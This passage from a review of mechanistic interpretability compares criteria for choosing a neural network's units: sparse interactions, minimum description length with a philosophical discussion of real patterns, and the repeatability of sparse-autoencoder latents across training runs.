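Early work looked for blocks among ordinary neurons. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, connected neurons in adjacent layers by edges whose strength was the absolute value of the weight between them. An algorithm then divided the graph into 12 clusters, $X_1$ to $X_{12}$, which they scored by

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_i \frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

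Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that leave a cluster, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the strengths of all the edges at each of the cluster's neurons. Each term is therefore the share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it, and a low total means the clusters are well separated. Because uneven weights can produce clusters by chance, they also scored copies of each network with the weights shuffled within each layer.

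Six large image classifiers were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but smaller convolutional networks often did no better than their copies. In an earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), five of ten networks trained on the CIFAR-10 image set were less clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled copies. The best evidence that the clusters reflect computation comes from networks that had to add the digits in two images placed side by side. Relative to their shuffled copies, these networks were more clusterable than networks that saw the same digit twice, as we would expect if separate groups of neurons handled the two images.

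Clustering neurons would miss blocks that appear only after a change of units, like those in the four-neuron example. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to choose units that interact sparsely. Their method works backwards from the output. In each layer, it discards directions along which activations hardly vary and rescales the rest to equal variance. It then calculates how each unit in the next layer responds to each direction on every input, applies a singular value decomposition to all these responses together, and drops the directions that have no effect. To test the result, the researchers used integrated gradients to measure how strong each connection was, then deleted the weakest until performance fell.

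They compared the new units with those from principal component analysis (PCA), which chooses directions by variance alone. In five small image classifiers, the new units always needed fewer connections than PCA's, and keeping about 25 between each pair of layers preserved good performance. One direction in each layer separated animals from vehicles. Setting that direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which suggests that the network used it to distinguish the two categories. In transformers trained on modular addition, the new units interacted more sparsely than PCA's across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three.

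The method barely helped with language models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could delete 80 to 95% of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, but the same was true with PCA's units. The connections across attention and MLP layers remained fairly dense, and the new units were no easier to interpret. The researchers suspect the problem was their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which rules out superposition.

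### Training a network to have few connections

Researchers can train a network to have few connections instead of searching a dense network for sparse interactions. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform the task while every node outside it was fixed at its average activation. The nodes are neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and the edges between them are nonzero weights. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

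One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The circuit's four main parts have 41 edges in total, including the nine in the circuit, so they are fairly isolated from the rest of the model. A circuit that counts nested brackets is much less isolated, with 283 edges connecting its six channels to the rest of the network.

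These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making them sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the models larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Within that range, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

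### One behaviour spread over several heads

Many language models have a "previous-token head", an attention head that attends mostly to the token just before the current one. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, one of the six heads in the second layer does this, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But other heads in that layer also attend to the previous token.

The subcomponents give a different picture. VPD splits the query and key matrices into rank-one pieces, so a head's attention score is a sum over pairs of pieces, apart from the small remainders:

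$$x^\top W_Q^\top R(\tau) W_K\, y \approx \sum_{c,c'} (V_{Q,c}\cdot x)\,\big(U_{Q,c}^\top R(\tau)\, U_{K,c'}\big)\,(V_{K,c'}\cdot y).$$

$R(\tau)$ is the rotation for two words a distance $\tau$ apart. The middle factor gives the strength of the interaction between query subcomponent $c$ and key subcomponent $c'$ at that distance, regardless of the text. Each head has its own $U$ vectors, but all the heads share the $V$ vectors, so one subcomponent can act in several heads. The layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 possible pairs.

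In one pair, the query subcomponent matters on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. In several heads, the two interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at long ones. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head where such attention had been high, while ablating any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference. Subtracting only this pair's contribution from the attention scores also removed this attention to recent tokens across heads.

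Several heads share the behaviour, but it depends mainly on one interaction between subcomponents. This is good evidence that the interacting parts are not the heads. Heads still matter because each one turns its scores into attention separately, and there is weak evidence that they copy different information from the earlier token.

Some subcomponents interact with more than one other. The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation and other boundaries, mostly at longer distances. Another query subcomponent, which responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", interacts more sparsely. It interacts mainly with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one for words such as "there", and mostly in a single head.

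### Interactions inside an MLP

Pairs of subcomponents are harder to separate in an MLP, where many of them can feed the same neuron before the nonlinearity. Bushnaq and colleagues made a preliminary estimate of these interactions with

$$I_{c,c'} = \frac{\sum_i |U_{ic}|\,|U_{ic'}|}{\sum_i U_{ic}^2}\cdot\frac{\sum_t |s_{tc}|\,|s_{tc'}|}{\sum_t s_{tc}^2},$$

where $U_{ic}$ is the weight from subcomponent $c$ to neuron $i$, and $s_{tc}$ is the subcomponent's activation at token $t$ multiplied by its causal importance. The first fraction is large if both subcomponents feed the same neurons, and the second if they are active together. Suppose $c$ has weights (2,0) and is active on ten tokens, while $c'$ has weights (1,1) and is active on four, two of them shared with $c$. If every activation has strength 1, then $I_{c,c'} = 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. In the other direction, $I_{c',c} = 1 \times 0.5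 = 0.5$, since $c$ matters more to $c'$ than the reverse.

In the first layer, most entries were far below 1, the value for a subcomponent's interaction with itself. Many of the large entries were either in blocks, between subcomponents of the same component, or in stripes, where a few subcomponents interacted with nearly all the others. This resembles Simon's matrix with some hubs added. However, the blocks are partly a product of the method, because the researchers grouped subcomponents that tend to matter at the same tokens, and the measure rises with that overlap. The second layer had especially many interactions, which the researchers take as a possible sign that its decomposition is flawed. The measure also doesn't show whether an interaction affects the model's output.

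### Imposed sparsity and dense computation

Researchers can impose sparse structure through training. Filan and colleagues made small networks more clusterable by adding a penalty, with little loss of accuracy, and Gao and colleagues' models are sparse by construction. The resulting structure is a real property of the network rather than a convention, since any analyst can find the zeros in the weights. But a sparse model is not, on its own, evidence about how dense models compute.

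Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model has directions that control such choices, but not that it uses the same small circuit as the sparse model, because training had pushed the two models to be interchangeable.

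Whether a computation is sparse can depend on how it is described. Layer normalization divides every coordinate of the residual stream by a quantity computed from the variance across all of them, so a 768-dimensional stream has about 590,000 pairwise influences. In work on the local interaction basis, Bushnaq and colleagues made the variance a separate unit, which leaves only a few thousand connections but means that one unit affects every coordinate.

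Other computations can't be simplified even this way. A matrix between two ReLU layers of $n$ neurons contains $n^2$ numbers. If these numbers are unrelated, inserting extra linear units between the layers won't generally reproduce the matrix with fewer than $n^2$ nonzero weights. Such a layer has no sparsely interacting units, and a method that always returns some would be misleading. Comparison with shuffled networks can show that the apparent structure is no greater than chance. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

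### Ties, thresholds and predictions

Sparse interaction can fail the uniqueness test even in a tiny network. Suppose two neurons each pass their value to a linear layer, and two neurons in the next layer read the sum and the difference of those values. Treating the two separate values as the linear layer's units gives two incoming connections and four outgoing ones, while treating the sum and the difference as the units gives four incoming and two outgoing, so both choices have six connections in total. Nonlinear functions and varied data can break such ties, but Bushnaq and colleagues had no proof that the local interaction basis gives the sparsest interactions across a whole dataset.

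The criterion also depends on the analyst's choices, including how to measure interactions and how weak an interaction must be to be ignored. The "princess" graphs, with 150 subcomponents or six, show how much these choices can matter. Some comparisons don't depend on a single threshold. Gao and colleagues' circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at every level of accuracy they required.

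The best evidence of projectibility comes from the bracket-counting circuit, which estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. This happened in both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability, so what they learned from one circuit extended to new inputs and new networks. They based the prediction on what the weights did, and sparsity helped indirectly by making the circuit small enough to read.

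## Description length: units that give the shortest account

A circuit with few connections is easier to read partly because it takes less space to write down. The fourth criterion is that the best units give the shortest full description of the network, measured in bits. The sparse interaction criterion counts only connections, whereas a count of bits can also include how many units there are, how complicated each one is and how often the network uses it.

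### Bits for the model and bits for the data

Suppose a sender has to transmit some data $D$. The sender can first transmit a model $M$, and then whatever the receiver still needs to recover the data with the model's help. This is a two-part code, and its total length is

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model that minimizes the length of the model's description plus the length of the data's description given that model. A more detailed model takes longer to describe but usually shortens the description of the data, so extra detail is justified only if it saves more length than it adds.

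Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to SAEs. Here the model is the SAE's dictionary and the data are a network's activations. For each token, the sender lists which latents are active and how strongly. The receiver adds up the matching directions and gets the activations back, within an error that the analyst has agreed to tolerate. If the dictionary has $N$ latents, $n$ of them are active, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the list for one token takes at most about

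$$n\,(B + \log_2 N)$$

bits. The logarithm is the cost of naming a latent, which rises with the size of the dictionary.

A dictionary of 1,024 latents might have 40 active on a typical token, while a dictionary of 65,536 latents might achieve the same error with only 32 active. Naming a latent takes 10 bits in the first and 16 in the second. With 8 bits for each active latent's strength, the first description takes 40 × 18 = 720 bits and the second takes 32 × 24 = 768, so the sparser description is longer. Counting the bits needed to store the dictionaries widens the gap. If each latent's direction consists of 768 numbers at 8 bits each, the small dictionary takes about 6 million bits and the large one about 403 million.

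The order can change with the precision of the strengths, however.

| Bits per strength | 1,024 latents, 40 active | 65,536 latents, 32 active |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 720 | 768 |
| 14 | 960 | 960 |
| 16 | 1,040 | 1,024 |

At 16 bits, the large dictionary saves 16 bits per token. If its directions also need 16 bits per number, it takes about 793 million more bits to transmit than the small one, so it gives a shorter total description only after about 50 million tokens.

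### Why the sparsest dictionary isn't the shortest

Ayonrinde and colleagues did a similar calculation for GPT-2. An existing SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per strength. Sending all 768 activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one latent is ever active, but identifying it takes many bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report a total of 13,993 bits, but their own formula gives about 2,006. That is still more than the SAE needs, but by a much smaller margin. They add that the comparison slightly favors the SAE, since it recovers only 93% of the variance and the other two descriptions are exact.

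They also trained SAEs of various sizes on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Latents in the narrow dictionaries were small fragments or points, and latents in the widest ones looked like whole digits from the training set. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that can be parts of several digits. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small dataset, and people judged strokes to be the sensible parts by looking at the pictures.

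Counting bits also gives a rule for when to split features. Suppose two binary features, A and B, are each present on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one latent for A and one for B, or three latents that are never active together: "A only", "B only" and "both". The second dictionary always has fewer active latents on average, so an analyst who cares only about sparsity will always split. To count bits, we code each latent separately, so a latent that is active with probability $p$ takes $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits per token.

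| How often A and B occur together | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 8% of tokens (strongly correlated) | 0.938 bits | 0.685 bits |

So splitting is a waste if the features are independent and saves bits if they usually occur together.

This result depends on coding the latents separately. Knowing which of the two latents are active is enough to work out which of the three would be, and vice versa, so a code that used the correlations between latents would need the same number of bits for both dictionaries (0.938 in the first row and 0.680 in the second). Ayonrinde and colleagues insist on separate coding because people need to understand one latent without checking all the others, which is a good reason but concerns the readers of the description rather than the network.

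They do allow one kind of dependence: a narrow latent can be active only if a broader one is. The sender first states whether "animal" is active and, only if it is, whether "bird" is too. If 10% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, this takes 0.569 bits per token, compared with 0.573 for separate latents for "bird" and "other animal". The difference is tiny here, but the nested description is never longer, and it keeps both the broad unit and the narrow one.

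### Every description is in some language

A description's length depends on the language, and a theorem from the 1960s limits how much. Let $K_U(x)$ be the length of the shortest program in the programming language $U$ that prints $x$. Andrei Kolmogorov showed that for any two languages $U$ and $V$ that can express every computation, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad\text{for every } x.$$

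A program in $U$ can consist of an interpreter for $V$ followed by the shortest program in $V$ that outputs $x$. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on $x$, so it adds a fixed number of bits. The same proof works with $U$ and $V$ swapped.

With unlimited data, the constant $c$ hardly matters, because a model that saves even one bit per token eventually leads by more than any fixed number of bits, and so gives the shorter description in every language. But a network has a fixed number of weights, so more data can't widen the gap between two decompositions of them. The theorem guarantees that two languages rank two descriptions the same way only if their lengths differ by more than $2c$, because a change of language could make one description $c$ bits longer and the other $c$ bits shorter. If two decompositions of the same weights take 100,000 and 100,400 bits in one language and $c$ is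 1,000, another language could reverse their order.

Running the network on more text helps to choose between decompositions only if they take different numbers of bits per token. The grue-like units $u$ and $v$, which swap French and German at token 500, can take exactly as many bits per token as the ordinary French and German units $F$ and $G$. Suppose describing the switch at token 500 takes 30 extra bits in an ordinary language. In a language with $u$ and $v$ as its basic terms, $F$ and $G$ need those 30 bits instead. The difference stays at 30 bits however much text the analyst adds, and which pair has the shorter description depends entirely on the language. David Lewis demanded a vocabulary of natural properties to prevent this dependence on language.

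The theorem is also of limited practical help, because it covers only languages that can express every computation. The formula for SAEs is a much more restricted code. A choice such as the number of bits per strength changes the description length of every token, so the total difference grows with the amount of data.

One response is to choose the code openly for its usefulness to people. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a code that gives simpler interpretations shorter descriptions, so that shorter descriptions are also easier to understand. This relies on the hope that networks often exploit regularities that people can grasp. If a network has no such regularities, the search will fail to find a shorter description. Units chosen this way are the best ones for a certain kind of reader, which is a more modest claim than that they are the network's own.

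### Counting bits in the weights

Braun and colleagues derived their three requirements for parameter components from the minimum description length (MDL) principle. They aimed to minimise the total description length of the components that the network uses on each input. VPD also requires ablations to preserve the output, and it counts bits in two places.

The first is a penalty on frequent use. VPD already penalises the number of subcomponents that are important at each token, but this doesn't separate two unrelated circuits that fit in a single rank-one piece. Suppose circuit A matters at 250 tokens and circuit B at 250 others. One combined subcomponent is important 500 times and two separate ones 250 times each, so the total penalty is the same. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a toy model of 64 circuits in which groups of eight can share a rank-one piece. They also saw signs of the problem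 in their language model, where some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative.

They therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses. For a subcomponent that is fully important at $s$ tokens and unimportant elsewhere, the penalty is proportional to $s\log_2(1+s)$. In the example, this expression is about 4,484 for the combined subcomponent and totals about 3,986 for the two separate ones, so training now favors separating them.

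The logarithm comes from an argument about rounding. Storing each number in a subcomponent with $b$ bits leaves an error $\delta$ proportional to $2^{-b}$. Suppose this error is harmless wherever the subcomponent is unimportant, and raises the divergence from the original output by about $a\delta^m$ wherever it is important. Keeping the total below some limit $\epsilon$ requires $s\,a\,\delta^m < \epsilon$, and therefore

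$$b > \frac{1}{m}\log_2 s + \text{constant}.$$

If $m = 2$, a subcomponent that the network uses four times as often needs one more bit for each of its numbers. Describing it again at each of its $s$ uses then takes a number of bits that includes a term proportional to $s\log_2 s$. The argument assumes that $a$ and $m$ are about the same for every subcomponent and every token. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the penalty largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best choice.

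VPD counts bits again when it assembles subcomponents into components. A grouping into $k$ components costs

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the number of tokens at which at least one member of group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the number of rank-one pieces in it. The $\log_2 k$ term is for a reader who already has the whole list of components and only needs to know which ones are in use. The $\alpha r_i$ term is for a reader who is looking at a single token and needs the components themselves.

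Consider two subcomponents that are important equally often, at $s$ tokens each, and let $q$ be the share of those tokens at which both are. Kept apart, they cost $2s(\log_2 k + \alpha)$. Merged, they form a group with two pieces that is important at $(2-q)s$ tokens, which costs $(2-q)s(\log_2 k + 2\alpha)$. If $k$ is large enough that losing one group hardly changes $\log_2 k$, merging is cheaper when

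$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

With $k = 10{,}000$, two subcomponents that are important together half the time merge if $\alpha$ is below about 6.6, and two that are important together 90% of the time merge if it is below about 60. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore sets how often two subcomponents must be important together to count as one part.

The analyst chooses $\alpha$, and a literal count of bits wouldn't be a good substitute for that choice. A rank-one piece of one of the model's MLP matrices has 3,840 numbers. At 8 bits each, $\alpha$ would be about 30,700, and two such pieces would merge only if they were important together more than 99.9% of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a measure of how much they care about the second reader, and they didn't tune it carefully, partly because most subcomponents made sense without grouping. The method also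 groups subcomponents only by whether they are important at the same token. In an induction head, the query and key pieces may act at different tokens, so the method could leave them in separate components even though neither is useful without the other.

The description length used for grouping also leaves out the bits needed to send the list of components, because the list is sent only once. That is reasonable for a list of fixed size, but not for a lookup table with one component per input. With a million inputs, naming the right component for each input takes only 20 bits, while naming 205 subcomponents out of 10,000 takes about 2,700, so the lookup table gets a far shorter description. A full two-part code reverses the result, because each of the million components would be used only once and could easily take hundreds of thousands of bits to send. VPD avoids the problem because its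 ablation requirement rules out lookup tables before grouping starts.

### A description of what?

Some short descriptions explain very little. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) contrasts Kepler's laws with a stenographer's shorthand copy of the record of the planets' positions. Both are shorter than the original record, but only Kepler's laws help us understand how planets move.

Bushnaq and colleagues raise a similar question about their own method. They want a short description of the computation, but an SAE gives a short description of activations, and VPD gives a short description of the weights that matter on an input. The length of the list of weights is only a proxy for how long a description of the computation would be. For example, two inputs might each need ten subcomponents in an MLP. On one input, each subcomponent feeds its own neurons, and ten separate explanations are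 enough. On the other, all ten feed the same neurons, and the nonlinearity can make the effect of each depend on the other nine, so the computation is much harder to explain though the list is no longer. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and they consider this an open problem.

### Real patterns

The idea that compression can show what is real, and not only what is convenient, comes from Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*. Dennett was defending the reality of beliefs, but the main example is a set of six printed frames. Each has 900 black and white dots that form a row of black bars, with varying amounts of random noise on top. The argument goes roughly as follows:

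1. A pattern is something that an observer could in principle detect.
2. The bit map, which lists every dot in turn, takes 900 bits and can transmit any frame, with or without a pattern.
3. According to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, a series is random if and only if no description of it is shorter than the bit map.
4. If a shorter description does exist, the series therefore has a pattern, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

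So a pattern is real if some description that uses it beats the bit map.

This standard is lenient enough to count the bars as real even when a quarter of the dots are wrong, as in one of Dennett's noisier frames. Suppose it takes 50 bits to describe the bars and 10 bits to point out each wrong dot. With nine wrong dots, the total is 140 bits. With a quarter of the dots wrong, listing the exceptions this way takes 2,250 bits, but a better code needs only about 730. That brings the total to about 780 bits, which is still less than the 900 needed to record every dot separately.

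Dennett anticipates the objection that naming a frame "F" would give it a short description. He replies that a general system needs names for all possible frames, and those names would be as long as the bit maps. But a general code can still favour one frame. For example, a code could use 0 for frame F, and 1 followed by a bit map for any other frame. Frame F then takes one bit, even if it is pure noise, and every other frame takes 901 bits. To exclude such codes, we again need a reason to prefer some languages to others.

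The standard also allows several real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both make money, and Dennett sees no need to call one right and the other wrong. Similarly, a small dictionary with a larger error and a large dictionary with a smaller error could both capture real patterns in a network's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a future version of VPD could offer a range of descriptions, from short and rough to long and accurate, instead of using a single cut-off.

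McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that compression can't separate real patterns from spurious ones. Any dataset is the sum of any pattern we like and a remainder, just as the activation (3,1) can be written as a sum in many ways. Suppose pattern P has a real cause, pattern Q has none, and P gives the shorter description. If we keep P's cause the same but change the other influences on the data, we can produce a new dataset that Q compresses better. P's cause is as real as before, so description length is a poor guide to whether a pattern has a real cause. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

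The example applies to SAEs, because a latent for French saves many bits on French text and almost none on English text, even though the network is the same. But McAllister's conclusion depends on a rule against assuming anything about which causes exist, since patterns in data are our only evidence of them. That rule is less restrictive for neural networks, because researchers can read the weights and remove a supposed cause to see what changes. The pieces (1,1) and (1,−1) sum to an activation, but that doesn't show that the network computes either of them.

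McAllister also criticises a stricter definition by the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross. They require a real pattern to support predictions, and they exclude it if another real pattern that takes less computation to unfold could support the same predictions. McAllister objects that this leaves at most one real pattern per dataset, for no good reason. Measurements of sea level, for instance, contain several patterns with different causes: a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator from the Earth's rotation, hills and valleys of up to about 150 metres from uneven gravity, and much smaller differences from tides and currents.

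Linguists and philosophers took up the question for language models in 2026. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argued that language models learn nontrivial linguistic structure, which they described as a real pattern in Dennett's sense. Nefdt and Ladyman, in *The language of real patterns*, questioned how the idea applies. According to Futrell and Mahowald's reply, Nefdt and Ladyman appealed to Dennett's example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. Complicated moving shapes emerge from that rule, whereas in language the simple theory describes a messy underlying mechanism.

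In that reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. Most people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it. There is probably no specific thing in their heads that is this belief, yet we can make good predictions by attributing it to them. Futrell and Mahowald think grammatical categories could be real in the same way, even if no circuit in a model corresponds to them. The philosopher Raphaël Millière was more hopeful that interpretability research will show which algorithms the models use, while Futrell and Mahowald expect the answers to be less clean.

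If they are right about beliefs, a real pattern need not be a part of the system. "Subject" and "verb" might give the shortest account of how a model handles agreement even if no neuron, direction or piece of the weights represents either. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) applies the idea to training, which it describes as a search for real patterns in the data, such as text or images. A network could use those patterns without dividing its own computation in the same way.

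### One code, many codes

Description length does well on the uniqueness test once the analyst has fixed a code and a tolerance, because it ranks all the candidates on one scale and exact ties should be rare in a trained network. But no program can find the shortest description in every case. VPD's grouping method chooses its merges partly at random to avoid getting stuck, so two runs may end with different components.

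The criterion does worse on independence, because the analyst chooses the language, the precision, the tolerance, the text and $\alpha$. Some of these choices may not affect the result. In the example with two dictionaries, the smaller one gives the shorter description at any precision below 14 bits, and Ayonrinde and colleagues used between 5 and 7. Similarly, if every pair of subcomponents were important together either more than 95% or less than 10% of the time, any $\alpha$ between about 1 and 125 would give the same result for each pair. Nobody has reported whether VPD's subcomponents have such a gap.

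Description length is closely connected to projectibility, because any model that predicts data can also compress it, and any compressor can make predictions. But this guarantees success only on data of the same kind. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats compression as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, because the regularities must also hold when conditions change. An analyst could check this for an SAE by keeping its dictionary fixed and measuring how many bits it needs for text in a new language or style. Passing this test would show only that the dictionary predicts activations, not what happens when someone removes one of its latents. VPD addresses that question through its ablations rather than its bit count.

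## Repeatability: whether a second analysis finds the same units

An analyst can test whether a decomposition is repeatable by analyzing the same network again with something changed, such as the seed, the dictionary size or the method. The network's weights are the same in both analyses, so if the two disagree about its units, the difference must come from the analyses.

### Deciding when two units are the same

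If we train two SAEs on the same layer with different seeds, latent 12 in one needn't correspond to latent 12 in the other, because the order of the latents is arbitrary. Researchers therefore look for pairs of latents whose directions have a high cosine similarity. One-to-one matching gives every latent its own partner and chooses the pairs that maximize the average similarity. Best-match pairing matches each latent with the most similar latent in the other SAE, so several latents can share a partner.

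| | Run 2: French | Run 2: fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1: French news | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Run 1: French fiction | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In this invented example, best-match pairing matches both latents from run 1 to the broad French latent, and both count as recurring at a cut-off of 0.7. One-to-one matching has to pair "French fiction" with "fiction". That match scores 0.5, which is below the cut-off, so only "French news" counts as recurring.

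With real SAEs, the choice makes little difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found essentially the same share of recurring latents either way. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%.

The cut-off matters more. Both teams used 0.7, which is far above chance but not strict. Among 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, the best match for a given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.14. But suppose one dictionary in a plane consists of the axes (1,0) and (0,1), and another consists of the diagonals (1,1) and (1,−1). No two perpendicular pairs in a plane differ more than these, yet each axis has a similarity of 0.71 with a diagonal, so a cut-off of 0.7 would count the two dictionaries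 as the same.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on an MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. Each latent has an input direction, which determines when it is active, and an output direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if both directions matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 for each direction. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

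They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia MLP. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So the latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur.

Latents that don't recur can still look meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could usually predict which passages would activate it. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words.

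Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They score two dictionaries of $n$ latents by their average similarity under the best one-to-one matching $M$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_M \sum_{(i,j)\in M} |\cos(a_i, b_j)|,$$

and report about 0.80 for SAEs trained on a language model's activations. They used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active at each token. This score is less at odds with Paulo and Belrose's results than it looks. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80 but only half the latents would pass a cut-off of 0.7.

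Song and colleagues also appeal to a uniqueness theorem. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ of a dictionary's $d$ directions, and no two different sums of this kind give the same activation. Then there is a set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ activations that only one dictionary can reproduce exactly, apart from changes in order and scale. The set has 940,800 members for 16 directions with three active, and the count grows to a 363-digit number for 16,384 directions with 64 active. A smaller set might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also requires zero error, which SAEs trained on language models don't reach.

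In a synthetic test with 16 known features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97. Agreement between runs rose along with agreement with the true features. This supports using repeatability as a sign of success, at least when the data are sparse sums of fixed directions.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units don't break down into smaller ones. They tested completeness with SAE stitching, which adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the new latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined SAE now counts it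 twice. The researchers can then replace the corresponding latents in the smaller SAE with the new one instead of adding it.

Researchers compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, both trained on GPT-2. In the larger SAE, 657 latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. New latents kept appearing as SAE size increased to 12,288 latents, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

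Larger dictionaries can also learn combinations of features in place of the separate features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one. Training that rewards sparsity therefore favours the combinations, though they add no information. This is worse than ordinary feature splitting because "blue square" overlaps with both "blue" and "square", so it doesn't belong to a single broader latent.

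Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the directions in another SAE's dictionary. They used 2,304 meta-latents to describe 49,152 latents, with about four active for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

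This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries aren't atomic, but weaker evidence that the meta-latents are the real parts. The meta-latents account for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the meta-SAE has the same bias toward sparse sums as the SAE it decomposes. The breakdown also doesn't show that GPT-2 computes "Einstein" by combining "science" with "Germany".

### Ninety-six runs

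Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent recurs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. All the SAEs saw the same data in the same order. For a latent with output direction $e_i$ in one SAE, the reappearance rate is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\right\},$$

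which is the share of the other 95 runs that contain a match. The average was about 0.75.

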